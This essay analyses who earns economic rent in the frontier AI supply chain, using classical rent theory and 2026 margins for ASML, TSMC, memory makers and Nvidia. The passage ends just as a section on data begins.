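# Who captures the rents from frontier AI and what that means for power concentration

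## What economic rent is and how it differs from profit

Economic rent is any payment to the owner of an input above the minimum needed to keep that input in its present use. The idea began with farmland, and economists now apply it to patents, broadcasting licences, star athletes and other things whose supply does not grow readily when their price rises. Frontier AI, meaning models at or near the best current performance, depends on a few such inputs, chiefly computing hardware, data and the trained models themselves. It matters how much of their owners' income is rent, because owners can lose rent to a rival, a tax or a customer who bargains hard and still keep supplying the input. They can also spend rent freely, including on political influence. Large and lasting rents may therefore add to power concentration, in which a small group gains the ability to impose its will on others without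 effective checks.

Profit is the revenue a company has left after its costs. Part of it is usually needed to keep investors from putting their money elsewhere, and that part is not rent. A company can therefore report a healthy profit and earn no rent. A company with a scarce asset may also earn rent but report no profit, because it passes the rent on, for example in the pay of a few researchers whom every competitor wants to hire.

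### The supply chain

A chatbot's answer depends on a long chain of suppliers. Equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands build the machines that print circuits on silicon. Foundries, the largest being TSMC in Taiwan, use those machines to make chips to other companies' designs. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and chip designers such as Nvidia design the processor and sell the finished product. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute and data to train a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough hardware could use to run it. Application companies build products on the model, which users pay for or get free. *Concentrating intelligence*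 (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) identifies compute, data and talent as the key inputs, and finds economies of scale and scope that may push the market towards a few firms. Some firms already span several stages. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of the same research, warns that developers will have growing reasons to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. Each stage's revenue is a cost to the next, so a rent at one stage comes from what other stages could have earned or from what users pay.

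### Differential, scarcity and monopoly rent

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo used "rent" only for what a tenant pays to use "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". If two farms are equally fertile but only one has drains, hedges and barns, tenants will pay more for that one, but Ricardo counted the difference as a return on the capital invested in the improvements. To explain why anyone pays for the soil itself, he supposed that three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same capital and labour (a quarter was a measure of grain). While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. Once a growing population needs the second grade as well, the best land rents for 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying that rent or using second-grade land for free. When the third grade is also needed, the rent is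 20 quarters on the best land, 10 on the second grade and nothing on the third.

Differential rent is the extra income from owning an input that is better or cheaper to run than the worst one still in use, and it can arise with any product. For example, three suppliers might each sell one unit of the same output at $10, with costs of $4, $7 and $10, including a normal return on capital. Meeting demand takes all three units, so the price has to cover the highest of the three costs. The supplier with that cost breaks even, and the other two earn rents of $6 and $3.

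Ricardo concluded from this that high corn prices cause rent, rather than the reverse. In his words, "a rent is paid because corn is high". If landlords gave up their rents, some farmers would be richer, but bread would cost the same. He also showed that progress can shrink rents. In one example, four successive doses of capital yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of corn, for a total rent of 60. An improvement then adds 25 quarters to every dose. If demand stays at about 340 quarters, the fourth dose is no longer worth applying, and the total rent falls to 30. Similarly, a general gain in efficiency can reduce the rent earned by owners of the best chips or models, unless demand grows fast enough to keep the worst ones in use.

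Suppose that, in the dollar example, all three suppliers are running at full capacity, nobody can add a fourth unit for a year, and buyers bid the price up to $12. Even the highest-cost supplier then earns $2 above cost. This is a scarcity rent, which arises because supply cannot grow enough to meet demand at cost. Or suppose that one owner buys all three plants and shuts the one with the highest costs, and the price of the remaining two units rises to $14. The owner now earns $17 in all, compared with $9 when three plants ran at a price of $10. The extra $8 is monopoly rent, and it lasts only as long as the owner can hold output down and keep a fourth plant from opening.

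| Supplier's cost | Surplus at $10, all three needed | Surplus at $12, no spare capacity | Surplus at $14, one owner shuts the dearest plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | $8 | $10 |
| $7 | $3 | $5 | $7 |
| $10 | $0 | $2 | closed |

Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), thought that scarcity rent and differential rent were two ways of measuring the same surplus, and that the choice between them was a matter of convenience. He treated monopoly rent as distinct. In his account, a sole owner of an irreplaceable resource who fully used it would earn only scarcity rent; monopoly begins when the owner restricts output to raise the price. Breaking up a monopolist should therefore increase output, but dividing a fully used resource among more owners would not.

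Marshall also pointed out that poor land lowers the rent of good land, though Ricardo can be misread as saying the opposite. If a flood destroyed the poor land, farmers would have to work the good land harder, corn would cost more and rents would rise. Likewise, a mediocre chip or second-rate model that people still buy holds down the rents of better ones.

### Quasi-rent and the profits of innovation

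Unlike soil, a machine or a trained model has to be made, and someone has to pay for that before it can earn anything. Marshall used the term quasi-rent for what such an asset, once it exists, earns above its running costs. In the short run this payment is unnecessary, since the owner would keep the machine going for anything above those costs. Over a longer period it is necessary, because nobody builds the next machine without confidently expecting quasi-rents. Marshall observed that an industry can stay fairly active for a year or more while earning little beyond its running costs, but owners do not replace its equipment. He treated slow improvements to farmland the same way, writing that the income from them is a surplus above the direct costs of growing the crop but not above its total costs.

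A model might cost $1 billion to train and earn $1.5 billion above its running costs before newer models make it outdated. That $1.5 billion is its quasi-rent. Subtracting the training cost leaves $0.5 billion, which must still cover a fair return for the investors' risk. If they wait two years for their money and could have earned 15% a year on equally risky projects, they need $1.32 billion back, which leaves a surplus of about $0.18 billion. If the risk calls for 25% a year, they need $1.56 billion, and the model has made an economic loss. A developer who expects one such model in three to earn nothing expects an average of $1 billion per model, which equals the cost of training, so the $0.5 billion left from each success only covers the failures.

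The economist Joseph Schumpeter described a further kind of surplus, one that exceeds all costs but does not last. In *The Theory of Economic Development* he defined the entrepreneur's profit as receipts minus all outlays, including a wage for the entrepreneur's own work, rent on the entrepreneur's own land and a premium for risk. His main example is a weaving industry that uses only hand labour until someone introduces a power loom, with which one worker produces as much as six did before. The newcomer profits if the price of cloth does not fall too far, if the loom costs less per day than the wages of the five workers it replaces, and if the newcomer's buying does not drive up the price of labour and materials too much. Others then see the profit and copy the loom, output grows, and the price of cloth falls until it only covers costs again.

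While it lasts, the loom owner's gain looks just like the $6 in the example of the three suppliers. But anyone with credit can order another loom, which isn't possible with a field. According to Schumpeter, the gain goes to the person who brings the loom into use, not to the inventor or the workshop that builds looms to order.

### Why accounts and share prices mismeasure rent

No company reports its rent, so analysts rely on figures that companies do report, most often gross margin. This is revenue minus the direct cost of what was sold, as a share of revenue. If the model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $2.5 billion of revenue against $1 billion of running costs, its gross margin is 60%. Of the 60 cents left from each dollar of revenue, 40 repay the training cost, and the other 20 must cover the investors' return before any of it can count as rent. Bork and Sidak (2013) argue more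 generally, in *The Misuse of Profit Margins to Infer Market Power*, that high margins are consistent with vigorous competition in industries with heavy sunk investment.

Economists have a more exact version of the margin. The Lerner index, which Abba Lerner published in 1934, is

L = (P − MC) / P,

where P is the price and MC the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. It runs from 0 under perfect competition towards 1. For a firm that maximises its profit it equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. For the model above, with a constant running cost per unit, the index is 0.6, the same as the gross margin, and for the same reason it overstates the rent: marginal cost leaves out the training. Had the training cost $1.5 billion, the index would still be 0.6 and there would be nothing left over at all. As Elzinga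 and Mills, in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, explain, Lerner wanted to measure how far a price departs from the social ideal of marginal cost, and he knew that a firm with no profit could score well above zero. In industries with large up-front costs, such as software and drugs, they consider pricing at marginal cost neither feasible nor desirable.

In a 1995 case against Eastman Kodak, the Justice Department's expert estimated the elasticity of demand for Kodak's film at 2, which implies a Lerner index of 0.5 and a price twice the marginal cost. The American court refused to infer market power from this, because the film business had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost did not include.

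The index is more useful for showing what limits a dominant firm. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner popularised a version for a large seller that faces many small ones:

L = s / (ε + (1 − s)·ε_f),

where s is the large seller's market share, ε the elasticity of demand in the whole market and ε_f the percentage by which the small rivals expand their output when the price rises by 1%. Take a seller with 80% of the market and ε equal to 1. If rivals cannot expand, L is 0.8. If they expand by 5% for each 1% on the price, L drops to 0.4, at the same market share. Elzinga and Mills caution that the formula leaves no room for differentiated products or for a few large rivals who watch one another, and the market for AI models has both.

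Accounting profit does subtract fixed costs, but often in the wrong year. A developer that charges the $1 billion of training to the year it occurs reports a loss of $1 billion and then a profit of $1.5 billion. If it spreads the cost over the model's selling life, it reports a profit of $0.5 billion and no loss. Fisher (1987), in *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power*, showed that this sort of error can be large even without economies of scale. Its size depends on the cost of capital, the firm's growth rate, the depreciation method and especially how the benefits of an investment spread over time. Profit is therefore especially hard to measure for a fast-growing company that pays for next year's model out of this year's sales. *The Proper Measure of Profits for Assessing Market Power* (2023), an article on the website of the consultancy Brattle, describes a better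 calculation, which identifies the investments and their returns, works out the rate of return, and compares it with a normal one. The last step is the contentious one, because nobody can observe what return investors in an untested technology should have required.

Share prices can also hide rent. Suppose an asset cost $100 million to build and earns $20 million a year indefinitely, when a normal return is 10%. Half of its income is rent. Investors will value the asset at $200 million, and whoever buys it at that price earns an ordinary 10%. The first owner has collected the value of the future rent in the sale price. Marshall complained that promoters of American trusts exploited this by floating a near-monopoly at an inflated price and then telling critics that shareholders were getting only a moderate return. One remedy is to divide market value by the cost of replacing the assets. This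 ratio, called Tobin's q, is 2 here. But a high q may also reflect rents that investors expect and that never arrive, or know-how that accountants left out of the replacement cost.

### Four tests of a durable rent

If reported figures are this unreliable, it helps to look at the asset itself and ask what could end its rent. Marshall explored this question by imagining a meteor shower that drops a few thousand stones harder than diamonds, all in one place, where people gather up every one. The stones cut anything and never wear out, and nobody will ever find more. Their owners earn rent in the strictest sense, which depends only on the number of stones and industry's demand for them. Marshall then changed the assumptions one at a time until the rent disappeared, and his variations provide most of the questions to ask about a chip, a dataset or a set of model weights.

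An asset can earn scarcity rent until others duplicate it, so the rent depends on how much time and money a rival would need to make an equal. A plant that takes four years to copy can earn four years of scarcity rent. Marshall imagined valuable stones scattered over public ground, where a patient searcher would now and then find one. People would search until the expected find just repaid the effort, so in the long run a stone would be worth what it cost to find.

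Substitutes limit rent. As long as some of the indestructible stones were doing jobs that hard steel tools could do equally well, no stone could be worth much more than the steel tools that would replace it in those jobs. A substitute can therefore be worse in general and still cap the rent, provided it is good enough for the least demanding job in which people use the scarce asset.

Whether an innovation earns rent depends partly on whether its owner can exclude others from using it. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which its owner has kept secret, with the simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems that anyone who reads it can use. The algorithm was enormously valuable but earned its inventor no rent. Patents offer limited protection, since competitors can often invent around them at modest cost and proving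 infringement is expensive. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it works.

The rent an asset earns depends on how quickly it loses value. In Marshall's last variation, the stones are brittle and soon break, but an inexhaustible store supplies new ones at a steady cost, so the income from a stone stays close to ordinary interest on that cost. Obsolescence has the same effect as breakage. An asset may be impossible to copy, replace or steal and still earn very little over its lifetime if something better appears after eight months. Whether the owner loses out depends on who makes the better asset. If the same company does so each time, its successive short-lived rents can add up to a long-lasting one.

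### Why inventors often lose the returns

An invention can do well on all four tests and still enrich somebody other than the inventor. Teece, an economist of innovation, began with the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at the British company EMI, which launched it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, servicing and support to use the machine, and EMI could provide little of that. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and both could take a scanner apart and copy its essentials. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

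Teece's explanation rests on complementary assets, the other things an invention needs before it can earn money, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Some are generic, so an inventor can hire them from many suppliers on similar terms. Others are scarce and specialised to the invention. When the invention is easy to imitate and someone else controls a scarce specialised asset, that owner can set the terms because it has no competitors, while the inventor has many. Teece argues that in the extreme case the owner could take all the profit. An inventor with strong protection against copying does better, because it has time to build or buy the missing assets.

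The British glassmaker Pilkington had strong patents on its float process, which was introduced in 1959 and had cut the cost of making plate glass by about 75% by 1974. But Pilkington could not build plants all over the world by itself, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to consumers. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, uses the case to argue that pioneers of technologies with very many uses typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because no single firm can own everything those uses require.

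Teece put AI in this class. He noted that much deep-learning software was freely available, so an advantage had to come from complements such as large amounts of good training data and a distinctive product. He was writing before today's language models, whose developers spend far more on training and mostly keep their best weights secret, which should make imitation harder than he assumed. His evidence is also a collection of cases, so we can't infer from it how often inventors lose. He also lists pioneers that held on for decades, including Intel in microprocessors and Genentech in biotechnology.

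His rule that profits flow to the bottleneck, the scarce asset that everyone else in the chain needs, also applies to AI, as does his warning that the bottleneck can move. If many companies can train a comparable model but few can supply the chips, the rule implies that chip suppliers and data centre owners capture the rent. If compute becomes plentiful while the best weights stay hard to match, the rent moves to the developers. If both become easy to get, it goes to whoever controls access to customers or, if nobody does, to users through lower prices.

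## Which computing suppliers earn rents

Teece's bottleneck rule is easiest to check in hardware, because the main suppliers publish quarterly accounts. The latest accounts cover the summer and autumn of 2026, when customers wanted more compute than the industry could build. In the table, operating margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, research and overheads.

| Company | Quarter ending | Gross margin | Operating margin | Company's forecast of next quarter's gross margin |
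|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | September 2026 | 57.5% | – | about 57% |
| TSMC | September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% | 65–67% |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% | 71–72% |
| Micron | early September 2026 | 87.0% | 82.3% | about 86% |
| SK Hynix | September 2026 | – | 80% | – |

Nobody can currently replace ASML, yet it keeps a smaller share of its sales as profit than TSMC, Nvidia or Micron. Memory makers keep the largest share, even though their products are the closest to a commodity in the supply chain. So a supplier that is hard to replace can earn a rent, but the size of that rent also depends on how the supplier sets its prices.

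### ASML and TSMC

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip. A rival would have to reproduce decades of know-how and a network of specialised suppliers, such as the German optics company Zeiss. Chipmakers can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each wafer several times, but every extra pass adds cost and defects, so this substitute only weakly limits what ASML can charge.

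Customers also depend on ASML after buying a machine. *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results by the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes the rise in gross margin from 54% to 57.5% in one quarter mainly to upgrades that make installed machines more productive. Service and upgrades brought in about €3.3 billion of the quarter's €11.7 billion in sales.

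ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), for a combined increase of 69%. It still expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Marshall reserved the word monopoly for an owner who restricts output, and a company growing this fast doesn't fit that description well. Its rent looks more like scarcity rent on know-how that others can't copy. ASML may still be expanding more slowly than several competing suppliers would, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

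TSMC's main rivals, Samsung and Intel, have struggled to match its most advanced processes. A competitor needs years to build a factory and more years to learn to run it with few defects. TSMC's factories therefore produce more working chips for the same money than its rivals' do, which earns it differential rent. At the moment it also earns scarcity rent. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an estimate that AI processors took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025 and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

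TSMC's older results give a rough idea of how much the boom has added to its profits. Its gross margin was 50% in the third quarter of 2010 (TSMC 2010) and 47.6% in the same quarter of 2019 (TSMC 2019), and in both periods it was profitable enough to keep building factories. The margin had reached 59.5% by the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC 2025) and was 66.4% a year later. On revenue of $46.7 billion, the difference between 66.4% and 50% is worth about $7.7 billion a quarter. This figure gives only the order of magnitude of the added rent, because TSMC's cost structure has changed and the older margins may also have included rent.

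TSMC also has to keep spending to stay ahead. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $13.8 billion in the latest quarter, or 30% of revenue. Gross margin fell from 67.7% the quarter before, and the company attributed most of the decline to the start of 2-nanometre production. These costs recur with each new process. But TSMC itself usually introduces the process that makes its old one outdated, so it earns a lasting rent from a series of temporary ones. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports an operating margin of 58.7%, which already accounts for research spending and the yearly depreciation of its plants.

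### The memory makers

Memory is an unusually pure case of scarcity rent. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make products that meet common standards, so customers can often switch between them, and none of the three has much software or other lock-in to protect it. They earn rents because they own memory factories during a global shortage of them.

Micron's recent revenue growth appears to come mostly from higher prices. *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, gives revenue of $54.2 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 87.0% for the quarter to 3 September 2026, against $11.3 billion and 45.7% a year earlier. These figures imply that the direct cost of what Micron sold rose 15%, from about $6.1 billion to $7.1 billion, while revenue nearly quintupled. If the cost of each unit stayed about the same, the price of each unit rose roughly fourfold. Micron was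 willing to supply memory at a quarter of today's price a year earlier, so it doesn't need most of the increase to keep its existing factories running.

Micron's margins are also high on products that don't owe them to the skill needed to make AI memory. Memory for phones and personal computers earned a 90% margin, as much as memory for the core data centre business, and memory for cars and other embedded uses earned 84%. The three companies can shift much of their factory space between kinds of memory, so a shortage in data centres raises prices for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* attributes the revenue growth to price increases and notes that the client business, which serves personal computers, was the only Micron unit to ship less memory that quarter.

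SK Hynix has done equally well. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. That is an operating margin of 80%, and the reported growth rates imply a margin of about 47% a year earlier. The company plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and is also building factories, so a shortage of money evidently does not limit the supply of memory.

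SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 because new processes are getting harder and factories take long to build (박, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, 2026). Micron expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). Both companies benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. Still, 14 large customers have signed contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity, usually for five years, so they must find its forecast plausible.

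Samsung also sells phones and runs a foundry, so its overall margin is a poor measure of what it earns on memory. But it sells memory in the same market and also benefits from the high prices.

### Nvidia

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year before, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Rent is hard to separate from the repayment of earlier investment, but this matters less for Nvidia than for memory makers and foundries, because Nvidia designs chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to others. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and its operating income was $77.5 billion. If those expenses had been twice as high, the operating margin would still have been 59%. Investors in a risky technology deserve some premium, but a business with so little plant would hardly need margins this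 high to stay in the market.

Programmers have spent almost two decades writing AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who moves to another chip has to rewrite or retest some of its code. Nvidia's newest hardware is also hard to match because the company designs the processor, the network and the whole rack together. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, credits Nvidia with advantages in software, reliability and the maturity of everything built around its products. These advantages give Nvidia a differential rent over AMD and other designers, and some monopoly rent from customers for whom switching would cost more than it would save.

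SemiAnalysis considers procurement Nvidia's greatest strength at the moment. Nvidia has reserved so much of TSMC's output and so much memory that buyers who want another company's chips often can't get enough of them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more. SemiAnalysis thinks he meant it, because higher wafer prices would hurt rivals with thinner margins more than Nvidia. If that reading is right, part of Nvidia's rent comes from keeping a scarce input away from others. A company can do that without reducing the total output of chips, so it doesn't quite fit Marshall's picture of a monopolist who shuts down capacity.

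Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will fall to 71–72%. A likely cause is the price of memory, so the fall may not mean that Nvidia's rent is shrinking. Rubin, the chip generation that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, carries much more memory than the one before. SemiAnalysis estimated in May that Nvidia was paying about $8 per gigabyte for the main type of memory in early 2026 and that the price could exceed $13 by the end of the year. It thought Nvidia might reasonably sell this memory at a 60% margin, compared with about 75% on the memory in the previous generation.

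Higher memory costs can lower Nvidia's gross margin without reducing its profit. If a system costs $25 to make and sells for $100, and memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia adds only that $5 to the price, the gross margin drops from 75% to 71.4%, but Nvidia still makes $75 on each system. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the company forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, excluding China. At a margin of 71.5%, that would yield a gross profit of $93 billion, up from $87 billion. Nvidia would give up its usual markup on memory, whose makers have raised their prices several times over.

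### Owners of installed chips

Anyone who already owns AI chips also benefits from the shortage. The clearest case is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since replaced twice. Its rental price fell until October 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that by May 2026 the price of a one-year contract had risen 40% from that low.

When a chip's rental price rises by 40%, the owner's quasi-rent, or income above running costs, rises by more. If an H100 rented for $2.00 an hour and cost $0.60 an hour in electricity, space and staff, its quasi-rent was $1.40. At $2.80 an hour the quasi-rent is $2.20, or 57% more, on a machine the owner bought years ago. Whether any of this counts as economic rent depends on what the owner expected when they bought the chip. An owner who planned for prices to keep falling has had a windfall, while one who paid too much in 2023 may only be recovering the money.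 An owner who had already rented out the chip on a long contract gains nothing until the contract ends, and until then the customer has compute at less than the current price.

The H100 has recovered even though newer chips are much better. The best GB300 systems, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, produce about 17 times as much output per processor as H100s in SemiAnalysis's tests, while the total cost of owning each processor is only about 70% higher. An H100 therefore costs about ten times as much per unit of output. It is like Ricardo's third-grade land, which people cultivate only because demand has grown so much. In his model the worst land in use earns no rent, but H100s are earning well above their running costs because nobody can quickly add enough of the better chips.

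A company that buys chips today at list price and leases them out at today's long-term rates earns little or no rent, because its return is roughly what it takes to attract the capital. SemiAnalysis estimates that a typical GB300 project at a "neocloud", a smaller cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, returns 15.6% a year over five years, and it treats returns of about that size as the minimum for going ahead. The owners who earn rent are those who bought before the shortage, or who can get an allocation now and lease the chips out at a price well above cost.

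### Why TSMC and Nvidia don't charge more

Memory makers raised prices until demand matched supply, or at least came much closer to it. SemiAnalysis estimates that prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. TSMC and Nvidia were also short of capacity, but they kept prices fairly steady and decided how much each customer would get. Nvidia's Rubin systems cost about $38.1 per watt of power they draw, according to the same analysis, compared with $37.4 for the GB300, but deliver more than twice the performance per watt.

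SemiAnalysis concludes that Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40% and that neoclouds and their customers would still benefit. A neocloud that buys Rubin systems at current prices has to charge at least $4.92 per processor-hour to earn 15.6% a year. A customer who could rent GB300s at the going rate, and who compared the two systems by advertised computing speed, would pay up to $12.25. At $8.00, the neocloud would earn 38% a year.

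The lower figure is more reliable. The $12.25 figure depends on GB300 rents staying the same when large numbers of faster chips arrive, but unless demand keeps up, they might well fall, as land rents do in Ricardo's theory when farming improves. Customers also seldom get the advertised speeds. Even so, modest corrections wouldn't close the gap. Lerner's index also suggests that Nvidia could raise its short-run profit by charging more. A gross margin of 75% would maximise that profit only if a 1% price increase reduced its unit sales by about 1.3%, and a company with a queue of customers should lose hardly any.

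Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain the price restraint as an investment, because Nvidia and TSMC want AI use to spread so that they can collect more revenue later. But while supply is fixed, Nvidia would sell the same number of chips at a higher price. Restraint can therefore enlarge the future market only if it changes who gets the chips, or leaves customers with money that they then spend on data centres and products. Both are plausible for Nvidia. Its largest customers design their own chips, so it has good reason to keep smaller clouds and many model developers in business, which it could not do by selling every chip to the highest bidder. The memory makers would also like AI to grow, but any one of them that held its prices down would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with two rivals.

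The desire to keep customers explains more, including the contrast with memory. A high price that raises profits this year can reduce them over five, because a large customer who feels exploited will pay to develop an alternative. Once Google or Amazon has designed a chip and rewritten its software, the design cost is sunk and the business may never come back to Nvidia. Similarly, Nvidia, Apple or AMD could help Samsung or Intel become a serious second source for advanced chips. In Landes and Posner's formula, rivals' ability to expand is close to zero this quarter and much larger over several years, so a company that plans ahead charges less than the short-run maximum. Memory makers are less likely to lose customers this way, since no cloud provider is about to build its own memory factory.

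TSMC's history supports this explanation. Its gross margin was close to 50% in both 2010 and 2019, and according to SemiAnalysis, the company deliberately gives up some profit in good years to protect its profit in bad ones. Chip designers who have watched TSMC do this for years trust that they can commit a new product to its factories without the price tripling once it's too late to move, which is part of why they don't look elsewhere.

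Fear of competition authorities may also discourage Nvidia from raising prices. Regulators are already scrutinising the company, and a steep increase during a shortage would attract more attention. SemiAnalysis offers some indirect evidence. Nvidia charges large and small customers similar prices for processors, but in a survey of cloud companies, one network switch could cost a neocloud twice what the largest cloud providers pay. Nvidia may be taking its extra profit where regulators are looking less closely. But ordinary bargaining power would produce the same pattern, because large clouds have engineers who can build a network from other suppliers' parts and neoclouds usually don't. The amounts are modest in either case, since paying 94% more for networking raises the cost of a whole cluster by about 10%.

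SemiAnalysis also thinks that the two companies have misjudged their market. It calls TSMC's pricing a strategic error and argues that Nvidia still assumed, in early 2026, that customers would pay less for each unit of compute over time. The results since then fit this only partly. TSMC seems to have been raising prices already, since its gross margin rose about nine percentage points in the year to mid-2026, although higher prices may account for only part of the increase. Nvidia's margin has stayed near 75% and is about to fall. A mistake should have become obvious after six more months of queues, and Nvidia could have corrected it when it launched Rubin. Its continued underpricing fits better with a motive of keeping customers dependent on it. SemiAnalysis also has an interest, since it sells its pricing models to investors and industry clients.

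Whoever holds an allocation receives the rent that the supplier forgoes. When TSMC undercharges for a wafer, the benefit goes first to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the other chip designers, whose gross margins are high partly for this reason. Nvidia then passes some of its own potential rent on to cloud providers and model developers, and through them to users. SemiAnalysis is right that the gap between the scarcity value of frontier compute and its contract price goes to customers further down the chain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that this gap is large, but also that the rents are flowing to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. Those companies do collect rents, but the gap is the part they don't collect.

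### What could erode these rents

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the most developed alternatives to Nvidia's processors. They can compete on cost without matching Nvidia's performance. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia charges $4 for every $1 of production cost. A cloud provider whose design partner took a 50% margin would pay $2, so a chip with the same production cost could do half as much work as Nvidia's and still cost the same per unit of work, before counting additional power and space. The lower price is a strong reason to switch for a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand and can adapt its own software. SemiAnalysis reports that the latest TPUs and Trainium chips have improved about as fast as Nvidia's.

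While capacity is short, however, these custom chips compete with Nvidia's for the same inputs. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's designs on the same 3-nanometre process as Nvidia's, and they need memory from the same three companies. Since a wafer used for TPUs could have been used for Nvidia processors, more custom chips don't add much to the world's supply of compute and may not lower what users pay for it. Google or Amazon keeps the rent that Nvidia would have earned, while TSMC and the memory makers earn the same as before. Custom chips will put more pressure on Nvidia's prices once TSMC has spare capacity and Google and Amazon can make as many as they want.

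Huawei depends much less on TSMC than Nvidia's other rivals do. Chinese factories make most of its Ascend processors, but export controls keep those factories from buying ASML's most advanced machines, which raises the chips' cost and limits how many Huawei can make. Ascend chips are nonetheless replacing Nvidia's in China. Nvidia already excludes China from its revenue forecast, so further losses there would hardly affect the $130 billion it expects next quarter. To compete outside China, Huawei would need both a large supply of chips and software that can compete with CUDA, and it's likely to run short of chips first. Over the longer term, Huawei's chips, unlike TPUs, could add computing capacity that earns no rent for TSMC, Nvidia or ASML's extreme ultraviolet monopoly.

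New factories would lower the scarcity rents of every supplier in the chain. SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to start its first factory at Yongin in 2027. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. But TSMC and the memory makers need machines from ASML to expand, and ASML's planned capacity is too small for the demand it foresees in 2027 and 2028. A sudden glut of chips in the next two years is therefore unlikely unless demand weakens.

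After past memory shortages, makers' profits have fallen sharply. Micron's gross margin was about 59% in its 2018 fiscal year and about 31% two years later. In fiscal 2023 it was about −9%, meaning that Micron's memory sold for less than its recorded cost. SK Hynix had an operating loss of almost 8 trillion won in 2023. Marshall's account of quasi-rent explains this pattern. During a shortage every maker orders new factories, which start production at about the same time a few years later. By then the makers have already spent the money, so they may keep producing even at prices far too low to repay the investment. Qimonda in Germany and Elpida in Japan went bankrupt after earlier gluts, which is one reason only three large makers remain.

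Some of today's profit compensates for the bad years in such a cycle, but probably not all of it. A company that keeps 80% of its revenue could lose a lot of money for several years and still come out ahead. SK Hynix's operating profit in the latest quarter alone was more than ten times its loss in all of 2023.

Memory makers argue in effect that long contracts will soften the next downturn. SK Hynix's agreements let prices follow the market within a preset range, which limits both falls and rises. But the agreements cover only a little over half of its capacity for two years, leaving the rest exposed to market prices, and customers with large stockpiles of memory would press hard to renegotiate. If memory prices returned to their level of a year ago, Micron's quarterly revenue would drop by about three-quarters while its costs barely changed.

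A fall in demand for AI would hit the suppliers at different times. Owners of H100s would be hit first, because their chips cost the most to run relative to their output and customers on one-year contracts can soon leave. Memory prices would fall next, within a few months. The quality of Nvidia's products protects it more than the shortage does, but its customers could delay new purchases and keep using the chips they have. TSMC would be left with expensive factories and too few orders, as in earlier downturns, and its steady pricing would then recover some of the income it gave up by not raising prices more during the shortage. ASML's revenue would probably decline last because its orders stretch over years, provided that chipmakers did not cancel or postpone them.

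## What data is worth to those who hold it

Developers need data as much as they need chips, but they pay far less for it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly announced data deals and gives prices for only 16, totalling $677 million. Nvidia's data centre revenue in its latest quarter was about 160 times that amount. Undisclosed payments would have to be enormous to change the comparison.

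### Why an indispensable input can be cheap

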